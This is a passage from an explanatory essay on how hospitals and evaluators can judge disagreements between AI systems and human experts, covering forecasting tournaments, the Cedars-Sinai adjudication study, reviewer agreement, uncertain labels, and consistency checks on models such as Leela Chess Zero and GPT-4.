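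The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In most pairs, both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome, so swapping their decisions would not change the number of errors. In the other 44 pairs, the doctors admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home 42 times, and did the reverse twice. None of the 1,000 rounds of swapping decisions within pairs did as well. Each swap that matters adds or removes one missed patient and one needless admission together, so the result does not depend on how bad each kind of error is.

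The doctors evidently knew something useful that the score leaves out. It may have been whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not among the nine facts. An AI system that reads the whole medical record might also have this information, so the result does not show that doctors could add anything to such a system. To find out, a hospital would have to repeat the test with all the information its own AI receives. It could also pair patients for whom the AI makes the same prediction. Alur and colleagues did this with the checklist's total score, and the doctors were right in 36 of the 39 informative pairs.

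One weakness of the test is that admission may affect the outcome. The test counts urgent treatment on the ward as evidence that admission was right, but a patient who goes home cannot receive that treatment. The researchers think the problem is limited, because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor decides on treatment, and patients who get worse at home usually come back. But they could not track patients who went to another hospital system.

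More generally, poor matching can produce false positives. In a simulation with 500 cases and an expert who had no extra knowledge, the test wrongly detected extra knowledge every time when all cases were paired, however dissimilar. With small samples, the test can miss extra knowledge that an expert does have. An expert had to be right in about 75% of pairs for the test to detect this knowledge reliably with 200 cases, compared with about 60% with 1,200 cases.

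ExpertTest shows whether an expert's judgments contain extra information across many cases, but not whether the expert was right in any particular dispute or should have the final say.

### Finding the cases where the expert helps

Exact matches between cases are rare in data such as X-rays. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead groups cases that a chosen set of algorithms cannot usefully tell apart, then checks whether experts' judgments predict the outcome within each group. A hospital then uses the experts' judgments only in the groups where they do.

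A test of this method used 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well across all the patients. But all eight algorithms answered "yes" for the same 148 patients (29.6%), and in that group every radiologist's answers correlated more strongly with the correct answers than any algorithm's did. The hospital can identify this group before any outcome is known, so the result doesn't come from searching for subgroups where the radiologists happened to do better.

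The result is weaker evidence for following a radiologist than it may seem. An algorithm that gives everyone the same answer has a correlation of zero by definition, even if that answer is usually right. The published detection rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients did have atelectasis, which makes it possible to count the disagreements:

| Reader | Times the reader answered "no" | Reader right | Algorithms right | Reader's accuracy on all 148 |
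|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 17 | 72% |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 29 | 66% |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 72% |
| Any of the algorithms | 0 | n/a | n/a | 72% |

When a radiologist contradicted all eight algorithms, the radiologist was right about half the time, which is still useful information. If all eight algorithms report atelectasis, the patient has a 72% chance of having it. A radiologist's "no" lowers that to 49%, and a "yes" raises it to 79%. Whether the "no" should change the treatment depends on the clinic's threshold, and a clinic that acts on any risk above 5% would act either way. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers, so the comparison may favour readers with similar training.

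The newer method compares experts with a chosen class of algorithms, whereas ExpertTest covers every algorithm that uses the same facts. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) explains that an expert can beat a chosen class either by knowing an extra fact or by using the same facts in a way those algorithms cannot. In the second case, a better algorithm could remove the expert's advantage. A doctor who has improved on one AI system's predictions may therefore not improve on those of the next system the hospital buys.

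### How AI systems and expert forecasters compare

Forecasting has some of the best records for this kind of comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions and the outcomes are soon known. In Metaculus's tournaments, a team of ten professionals competes with a team of the ten best bots, which Metaculus chooses by their results on separate questions. Metaculus scores the bots on a yes-or-no question by dividing the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of zero means both did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

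| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to giving the actual result a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The summer sample therefore doesn't show which team was better, or that they were equally good. Individual professionals still took the top four places when people and bots were ranked together.

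A tie on average does not show who is right in a given disagreement. In spring 2026, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly level. Someone who had to back one side on a single question would usually have done better with the professionals. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions (+3.5) and worse on yes-or-no (−2.5) and multiple-choice ones (−5.0). These differences might help in choosing whom to trust, but Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

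In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a separate comparison, in which several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

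Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market price. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it. A system can earn a respectable record by staying close to the price, but it adds information only when it departs from the price. Such a record is little help in deciding whether to believe the system in those cases.

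Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the related objection that questions such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo are unlike the new geopolitical situations its clients ask about. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound because a good record on football statistics is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting a coup.

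### Scoring a forecast before the event

When nobody can wait for the outcome, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that a forecast be scored against a stand-in, such as the average forecast of a crowd. The quadratic version of this score is the squared gap between the forecast and the crowd's estimate.

Scoring forecasters against a crowd's estimate can work well because a single outcome is weak evidence of the true risk, while the crowd's estimate might be within a few percentage points of it. If the crowd's errors average out to zero, this method favours the same forecasters as scoring against outcomes, and needs fewer questions. In data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found that their method was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

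In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict one another's forecasts. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports that forecasters using this method were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and that both groups were more accurate than a control group. The method is meant for questions that events will not answer in time, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes it for long-range risks to humanity.

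Both methods fail when a dissenter is right. On the Super Bowl question, the bots gave 20% and the professionals 78%, and the bots were closer to what happened. Scoring the bots against the professionals would still have given them a poor 0.58² = 0.336, while anyone who copied the professionals would have scored a perfect zero.

Reciprocal scoring can even reward people for withholding what they know. If the doctor has seen the reassuring sign and believes the risk is 3%, but the other forecasters have not seen it and will say 10%, the doctor gets the best score by also saying 10%. This matters less if everyone shares their facts first. But if the AI and the doctor disagree because one of them knows more, closeness to the consensus is the wrong way to judge them.

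### Which past cases are similar enough

A record of past accuracy applies only to cases like those it came from. In the hospital example, patients with previous lung surgery accounted for 30 of the 150 disagreements, or 20%. If the hospital opened a lung clinic and their share of disagreements rose to 60%, the AI's accuracy in disagreements would fall from 67% to 47%, even though the AI and the doctors diagnosed each group as accurately as before.

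The AI or the expert may have changed too. A software update, for example, may give the AI new strengths and errors, so its old record partly describes a different system. The record may also have been misleading from the start, if earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone saw or if the AI had learned the answers to past questions in training.

Counting only past disagreements that closely match the present one makes the record more relevant but smaller. The hospital may have 150 past disagreements, 30 involving lung surgery, and only two involving lung surgery in someone over 80. Two cases provide almost no evidence, and most of the 150 may involve a different kind of patient. Statistical methods can combine the large group with the small one, but someone must still decide which features make patients similar, and the doctor and the AI's developers may disagree about that too.

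## Asking a panel of other experts

When past disagreements are too few or too different to be a guide, a hospital can ask other experts about the present one. In *adjudication*, these experts review the disputed case and score both recommendations, without needing to wait for an outcome. Under the second-opinion rule, another doctor helps decide what to do, whereas adjudicators judge recommendations that already exist, often long after the patient has gone home.

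### The Cedars-Sinai study

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used adjudication to compare an AI system with the physicians of an online urgent care clinic, Cedars-Sinai Connect. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. The AI system, made by K Health, combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The physicians had to scroll down to read the AI's advice, and nobody knows how often they did.

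The study had five steps:

1. **Choosing the visits.** The clinic had 1,023 visits from adults with acute symptoms between 12 June and 14 July 2024. The researchers kept 461 in which the AI had given full advice, a physician had made the decision and the records were complete. All concerned respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms.
2. **Finding the disagreements.** A computer compared the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Everything matched in 262 visits, and at least one item differed in the other 199.
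3. **Scoring.** The reviewers were four physicians with at least ten years' experience. Two of them independently scored both recommendations in each of the 199 disagreements and in a random 85 of the 262 agreements. They spent about 20 minutes on each case.
4. **Discussing large differences.** If the two reviewers' scores for either recommendation were more than one level apart, a third reviewer joined them. The three discussed the case and recorded their final scores, which did not have to match.
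5. **Weighting.** Each of the 85 agreements counted about three times, so that the results would represent all 461 visits.

The reviewers used a four-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning or example | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Appropriate diagnosis, and treatment that follows guidelines | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | Treating a sore throat that is probably viral, contrary to guidelines | 9.1% | 12.1% |
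| Inadequate | Prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | Not sending a seemingly urgent case to an emergency department | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's advice scored higher than the physician's decision in 20.8% of all visits, lower in 11.3%, and the same in 67.9%. Most of the ties came from visits where the AI and the physician had recommended the same thing. If nearly all the unequal scores came from the 199 disagreements, as seems likely, the AI scored higher in about 48% of those, the physician scored higher in 26%, and they tied in 26%.

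The AI's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms, where it did better in 40.8% of visits and the physician did better in 9.2%. Without those visits, the AI would have done better in about 16% and the physician in about 12%. For vaginal symptoms, each did better in 14.4% of visits.

The reasons the reviewers gave most often for preferring the AI were that the physician had skipped a useful test, departed from guidelines or failed to refer the patient for an in-person examination. Their most common reasons for preferring the physician were that the AI had recommended an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, or that the patient had told the physician something different from what they had typed in the chat.

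### How far the reviewers agreed

A panel's verdict is more convincing if another panel would have reached it too. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each call 80% of recommendations acceptable. If they each chose at random at that rate, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 92% of the time, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

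The average kappa between pairs of reviewers in the Cedars-Sinai study was 0.756, which is high for medical judgments. But it was calculated from their final scores, and in 116 of the 284 reviewed cases, the reviewers had discussed the case in a group of three before recording those scores. Kappa for their independent first scores was probably lower.

A third reviewer was needed in only two of the 85 agreements, but in 114 of the 199 disagreements (57%). In each of those 114 cases, two experienced physicians had read the same file and rated the same recommendation at least two levels apart, for example "optimal" and "inadequate". The panel was therefore less reliable on disagreements, the cases for which a hospital would most want a panel.

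### Weaknesses of the design

*Blinding* means withholding information that could bias a reviewer. The reviewers did not know who the patient or the treating physician was, but they could tell which advice came from the AI because it had a different format. Their attitudes toward AI might have raised or lowered their ratings of its advice. In a future study, researchers could rewrite both recommendations in the same format and show them in random order. They could then ask reviewers to guess which was the AI's, to check whether the blinding had worked.

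The lack of blinding matters more because K Health paid for the study and its employees took part in the scoring. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation of the results, but Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic as a joint venture with K Health. Favouritism could account for the AI's entire lead if, in about 22 of the 199 disagreements (one in nine), reviewers preferred the AI when the physician deserved the higher score.

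The choice of cases also helped the AI. The researchers included only symptoms for which earlier work had found the system accurate. They then left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI could not determine with enough confidence whether the patient needed emergency care and so gave no other advice. Withholding advice in such cases is sensible, and the results apply to clinics that use the system that way. They don't show how good the AI's advice would have been for the excluded patients, whom the physicians still had to treat.

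The AI was at a disadvantage because the reviewers read a transcript of the video visit, which took place after the AI had given its advice. If a patient denied being short of breath in the chat and then admitted it to the physician, the AI could lose points for missing something it had no way to know. This is fair when judging which recommendation was better for the patient. To judge whether the AI was right given the information it had, reviewers should score its advice using only the chat and the medical record. They could then read the transcript and score both recommendations again, which would show how much of the physicians' success came from having more facts.

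Physicians were also at a disadvantage because they had seen the patient on video, while the reviewers had only the words. If a physician decided from the video that an eye looked healthy, the reviewers might see no reason for the decision.

The scale may favour the AI. "Optimal" care had to follow guidelines, and K Health had built rules based on guidelines into its system. Reviewers could make exceptions, such as for a patient about to travel, but the study still partly measures how closely each party followed the guidelines. That is probably a good measure of quality for unnecessary antibiotics, but it is a weaker one where the guidelines do not fit the patient.

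Zeltzer and colleagues had no follow-up data on the patients. This should have limited outcome bias, but it also meant that nobody checked the panel's preferences against what happened. The study is reasonable evidence that, when the system was confident, its advice for common complaints was at least comparable to the physicians' decisions. It is weaker evidence that the AI was better. In a single disputed visit, the scores of two or three reviewers may also depend on which reviewers were chosen.

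### When trained reviewers still disagree

Training reviewers to use a scale in the same way does not always make them agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated the same 360 answers, which four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. They rated eight qualities of each answer on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it.

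The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 indicates poor agreement. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

Averaging several reviewers' ratings gives a more stable result. The last column of the table shows an estimate, from a standard formula, of how many psychiatrists like these three it would take for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.75, which counts as excellent.

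| Quality rated | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |

A panel of 32 would give a stable average, but the average might not represent anyone's view. On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said an answer deserved a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough that the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores would give those 163 answers a 3, even though one psychiatrist considered them adequate and the other did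 not.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could resolve such differences. More discussion might produce agreement only because the psychiatrists gave way to one another, and relying on it means assuming that a correct answer exists. They also report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but on their five-point scale the average deviation was slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) than for answers that might support suicidal thoughts (0.598). It was lowest for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.461), about a seventh of a point below the figure for suicidal thoughts.

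These results may understate how well a panel would settle a dispute between an AI and a doctor. Part of the disagreement came from one psychiatrist being stricter than another, and a strict reviewer who takes a point off both recommendations doesn't change which one scores higher. But psychiatrists with different priorities might choose different replies. One who cares most about avoiding harm might prefer a cautious reply that sends the user to a crisis line, while one who cares most about keeping the user engaged might prefer a warmer reply. The study can't show how often that would happen, because it had only three psychiatrists and did not ask them to choose between two answers to the same message.

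Strictness seems to matter much less when the question is narrower. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments about whether an AI's answer met a specific criterion. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in these judgments, compared with 15.8% for differences between criteria. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual marking changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

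Neither the physician nor the criterion explained the other 81.8% of the variation. Some of it reflects differences in the quality of the AI answers rather than disagreement. Some may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

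A hospital therefore can't expect to fix the disagreement on its panel by removing a few difficult reviewers. Giving reviewers more information is more promising, though physicians still disagreed on 25.8% of cases where the question had enough context, compared with 35.3% where it didn't.

### How uncertain labels hide differences

When a panel's verdict is used as the reference label, the panel's uncertainty affects the score of anyone judged against it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation that when labels are only 70% reproducible, an AI's measured agreement with them can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. For example, suppose an AI matches a panel's yes-or-no labels on 70% of cases, and a second panel would change 30% of those labels. The AI will match the second panel on every case if it had disagreed with all the labels that changed, but on only 40% of cases if it had agreed with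 all of them.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that uncertain labels also make experts and non-experts look alike. They model an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to a question, another expert has a 60% chance of giving it too. Over many such questions, that expert will score about 60%, while someone guessing at random will score 50%. When 90% of experts agree, the expert will score about 90% and the guesser still 50%.

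One study tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled. Three other radiologists and several AI models then read the same images. The table shows how accurately they detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes.

| Radiologists who gave the majority label | X-rays | Accuracy of the three other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
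| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The radiologists led the AI by 26 percentage points on X-rays with unanimous labels, but by only 5 points on those with the most uncertain labels. The gap narrowed mainly because the radiologists scored much worse on the disputed X-rays, where they were graded against labels that two of five colleagues had rejected. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. Both models are from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems, but the effect of uncertain labels does not depend on the model.

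A more dramatic result in the same paper, on detecting an enlarged heart, deserves less weight. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's alarms that are correct. The radiologists scored only 0.02 higher than Gemini 3 over all the X-rays but 0.35 higher on the 162 with unanimous labels. Only about six of those 162 showed an enlarged heart. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised about 13 false alarms. Its accuracy trailed the radiologists' by about as much on the unanimous X-rays (7 points) as on all of them (6 points).

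Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement and relying mainly on the cases where experts agree. This is good advice for comparing readers overall, but it still favours people trained like the panel, who may share its mistakes. Shared mistakes are unlikely when readers are identifying a visible pacemaker but quite possible when they are diagnosing a subtle disease.

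The advice is less useful for settling individual disputes, because panels tend to split on those cases. Elangovan and colleagues point out that when a third doctor breaks a tie between two others, this adds just one more opinion, and a different third doctor might have reversed the result. The next table shows how much the result depends on which reviewers are chosen. It assumes that three reviewers are chosen at random from a large group of experts and vote independently.

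| Share of experts who favour the AI's advice | Chance that a panel of three favours it | Chance that two such panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 54% |
| 75% | 84% | 74% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% |

In the first row, most experts favour the AI, but more than a third of panels would side with the doctor. A hospital that recorded only the majority verdict could not tell such a case from one in the last row.

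### Scoring against a distribution of answers

One remedy is to keep all the experts' answers instead of combining them into one label. Suppose ten experts review the patient in the clinic example, and six would refer while four would send the patient home. Under a single label, referral counts as correct and the doctor's decision to send the patient home counts as wrong. If we keep all ten answers, referral scores 0.6 and the doctor's decision scores 0.4.

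If the AI and the doctor both predict how experts will answer, the choice of method can change which of them scores better. Suppose the AI predicts that 90% of experts would refer and the doctor predicts 55%. The table gives the squared error of each prediction, where lower is better.

| Prediction | Error against the single label "refer" | Error against the 60% who would refer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 90% | (1 − 0.90)² = 0.010 | (0.60 − 0.90)² = 0.090 |
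| Doctor, 55% | (1 − 0.55)² = 0.203 | (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.003 |

The single label rewards the AI for predicting a consensus that does not exist. Against the distribution, the doctor's prediction is much better.

Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the distribution of the panel's opinions because it distinguishes an AI that made a mistake from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. Jafari and colleagues would go further and ask experts to declare their general approach before they start, which would show the standard behind each rating. A hospital could then learn, for example, that reviewers who put safety first preferred the AI's advice while those who put engagement first preferred the clinician's, but it would still have to decide which approach suits its patients. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating wide disagreement as a warning that a case needs closer human attention.

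A panel needs enough reviewers to show how expert opinion is distributed, but 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two. If 80% of all physicians would favour one answer, two chosen at random will still split 32% of the time, so a one-to-one split is poor evidence that the profession is evenly divided.

People can also easily mistake the share of experts who favour referral for the probability of illness. If all ten experts put the patient's risk at 10%, all ten should refer, because the clinic's threshold is 4.8%. The share favouring referral would be 100%, but the patient would probably be healthy. A panel can avoid this confusion by reporting its risk estimates as well as its votes.

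Elangovan and colleagues warn that using the distribution of experts' answers does not supply the information that a divided panel lacks. When experts split six to four, someone who always gives the majority answer matches a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, and someone who guesses at random matches one 50% of the time. Telling the two apart would take many cases. Scoring against the distribution represents the experts' uncertainty more accurately, but it cannot settle their dispute.

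### Five tools that passed the test and disappointed

Agreement with expert labels can also fail to predict how useful an AI system will be. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study of the radiology department at a large American hospital, where managers, most of them practising radiologists, were evaluating five AI tools. All five had high published scores. The managers then tested the tools on the hospital's own images, using labels from its own experts. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and most are AUROCs.

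| Tool | Developer's labels | Published score | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumors | Four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age | Average of three pediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
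| Reading mammograms | Biopsy results | 0.93 | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Reading breast ultrasound | Pathology, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

None of the tools met the managers' expectations. One manager called the brain tumor tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumor. Looking for an explanation, the managers found that the labels left out much of what radiologists do. In daily practice, a radiologist compares a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. The experts in the mammogram study had worked without earlier images to keep the comparison with the AI fair, so the AI was measured against radiologists who could not work properly.

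The managers then began to doubt their own labels. They projected one of the neuroradiologist's tumor outlines on a screen, found patchy areas in it and argued at length about how each would have drawn it. For bone age, they realized they didn't know how closely the hospital's experts agreed with one another, or even with themselves.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels record experts' answers ("know-what") but not the practices experts use to deal with uncertainty ("know-how"), such as checking earlier images and using clinical information beyond the scan. The evidence supports this as one cause of the disappointment, but not the only one. Two of the five developers had used biopsies or follow-up, so their high scores did not rest on expert opinion alone. A tool can also do worse in a new hospital because its scanners and patients differ. For the two breast tools, the hospital replaced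 a stronger standard with a weaker one, so in some cases the tool may have been right and the hospital's radiologist wrong.

The managers did not always reject a tool after a poor result, and they continued with three of the five. They kept the brain tumor tool because they thought their existing method of measuring tumors was even worse. They kept the chest X-ray tool because it only moved urgent cases up the queue, where a false alarm does little harm and a radiologist still reads every image. The managers had begun to consider the harm a tool's errors would do, as well as how often it matched an expert.

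### Judging a system that is better than its judges

A panel may also mistake a good judgment for an error if the AI is better than the people on the panel. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that expert commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

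If a panel had scored AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol by how many experts would have played it, the move would have scored almost zero. AlphaGo won the game, but that doesn't prove the move was good, since the game had about 200 others. Go players can still test the move by exploring what follows from it, and strong programs can play on from the same position thousands of times. Doctors can't test a treatment decision this way because they can't return a patient to the same condition and try again.

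Medical researchers can sometimes test an AI against answers that do not depend on the judges' ability. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses a patient step by step. The researchers tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all with published diagnoses. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the AI was right in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet and 22% for those who could not. 박 also reports that the AI scored 80% and physicians 47% on cases from American emergency departments.

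An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the test works. The physician or AI starts with a two- or three-sentence summary and must ask for each further fact or test result. A language model with the full case file supplies only what they ask for. Another language model then compares their diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. To check this grading, physicians separately graded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 made by other physicians. Their agreement with the grading model (kappa) was 0.70 on the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 on the other physicians' diagnoses. In four of the five cases where the graders disagreed with the model, they thought it had been too strict.

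The AI's superiority would be much harder to see if graders didn't have the published diagnosis, which lets them recognize a correct answer even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Suppose a reviewer with the physicians' 36% accuracy marks a diagnosis correct only if it matches the reviewer's own. If their errors are independent and wrong diagnoses seldom coincide, the reviewer will mark about 30% of the diagnoses correct for an AI that is right 83% of the time (0.83 × 0.36), and about 13% for another physician with 36% accuracy. The reviewer would still rank the AI first but would think it wrong in most cases. If physicians tend to make the same mistakes, the reviewer could even rank the other physician above the AI.

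The physicians in the Microsoft study were generalists, and hospitals normally send cases this difficult to specialists or teams, a point the Korean report attributes to TechCrunch. The 36% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the best human experts. Every case also had a diagnosis that someone had eventually found and published, so a test like this can show that an AI finds answers most physicians miss, but not that it is right where every human expert has failed.

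Reviewers can do more than compare an answer with their own, however, and checking a recommendation can be much easier than producing it. In the Cedars-Sinai study, reviewing physicians noticed missing urine tests and unnecessary antibiotics that the treating physicians had overlooked. The reviewers had the guidelines, 20 minutes and two recommendations to compare. A panel may therefore be able to judge an AI that is better than any of its members, provided the AI's advice rests on facts and steps they can check.

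A panel's explanation can be more useful than its vote. If three experts reject an AI's prescription because the patient is allergic to the drug, anyone can check the allergy, and it doesn't matter that the AI is generally more accurate. If they reject it only because no doctor they know would prescribe it, they have shown that the advice is unusual. That is a good reason to look for an error if the AI is about as accurate as they are, but a weaker one if the AI has often been right when it disagreed with the consensus in cases with known answers.

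## Testing whether judgments are consistent when no answer key exists

A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome, and has no panel good enough to judge the AI, can still check whether each party's own answers are consistent. For example, the chance that a patient is ill and the chance that the patient is well must add up to 100%. If a doctor puts them at 60% and 50%, the reviewer can't tell which answer is wrong, but the two errors must total at least 10 percentage points, so at least one answer is off by 5 or more.

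Other rules connect more than two answers. Suppose the doctor in the clinic example answers four questions on separate occasions:

- The patient's risk of having the condition is 3%.
- A certain blood test has a 20% chance of coming back positive.
- If it is positive, the risk is 30%.
- If it is negative, the risk is 1%.

As in the earlier check on hindsight, the overall risk must equal the weighted average of the risks after each result, a rule called the law of total probability. That average is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%, so the doctor's four answers, which include an overall risk of 3%, cannot all be right. The conflict matters because the referral threshold of 4.8% lies between 3% and 6.8%. Either of two changes would make the answers consistent. The doctor could raise the overall risk to 6.8% and refer the patient, or lower the risk after a positive test from 30% to 11% and still send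 the patient home.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency tests for AI systems that may surpass the people judging them. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in some way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in the same way. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Programmers have long used similar tests on software whose correct output they did not know.

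"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" begins with chess, where programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its rating should stay the same if someone swaps the two sides' positions, or if a player makes the only legal move.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating shifts by more than 0.1 | Rating shifts by more than 0.5 |
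|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions before each estimate reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

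Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
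| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because the researchers scored it by taking the square root of the gap between the two sides of Bayes' rule. A gap of only 0.04 therefore counted as a strong violation.

For the legal test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made each record better or worse, for instance by changing the number of earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

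This test assumes that a longer criminal record should never help a suspect. Few people would dispute that, but similar assumptions can be false. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that a decision can justifiably reverse direction as a measurement rises, because many real relationships do. For example, very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a model can treat the middle range as safest without being inconsistent.

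### Results for newer models

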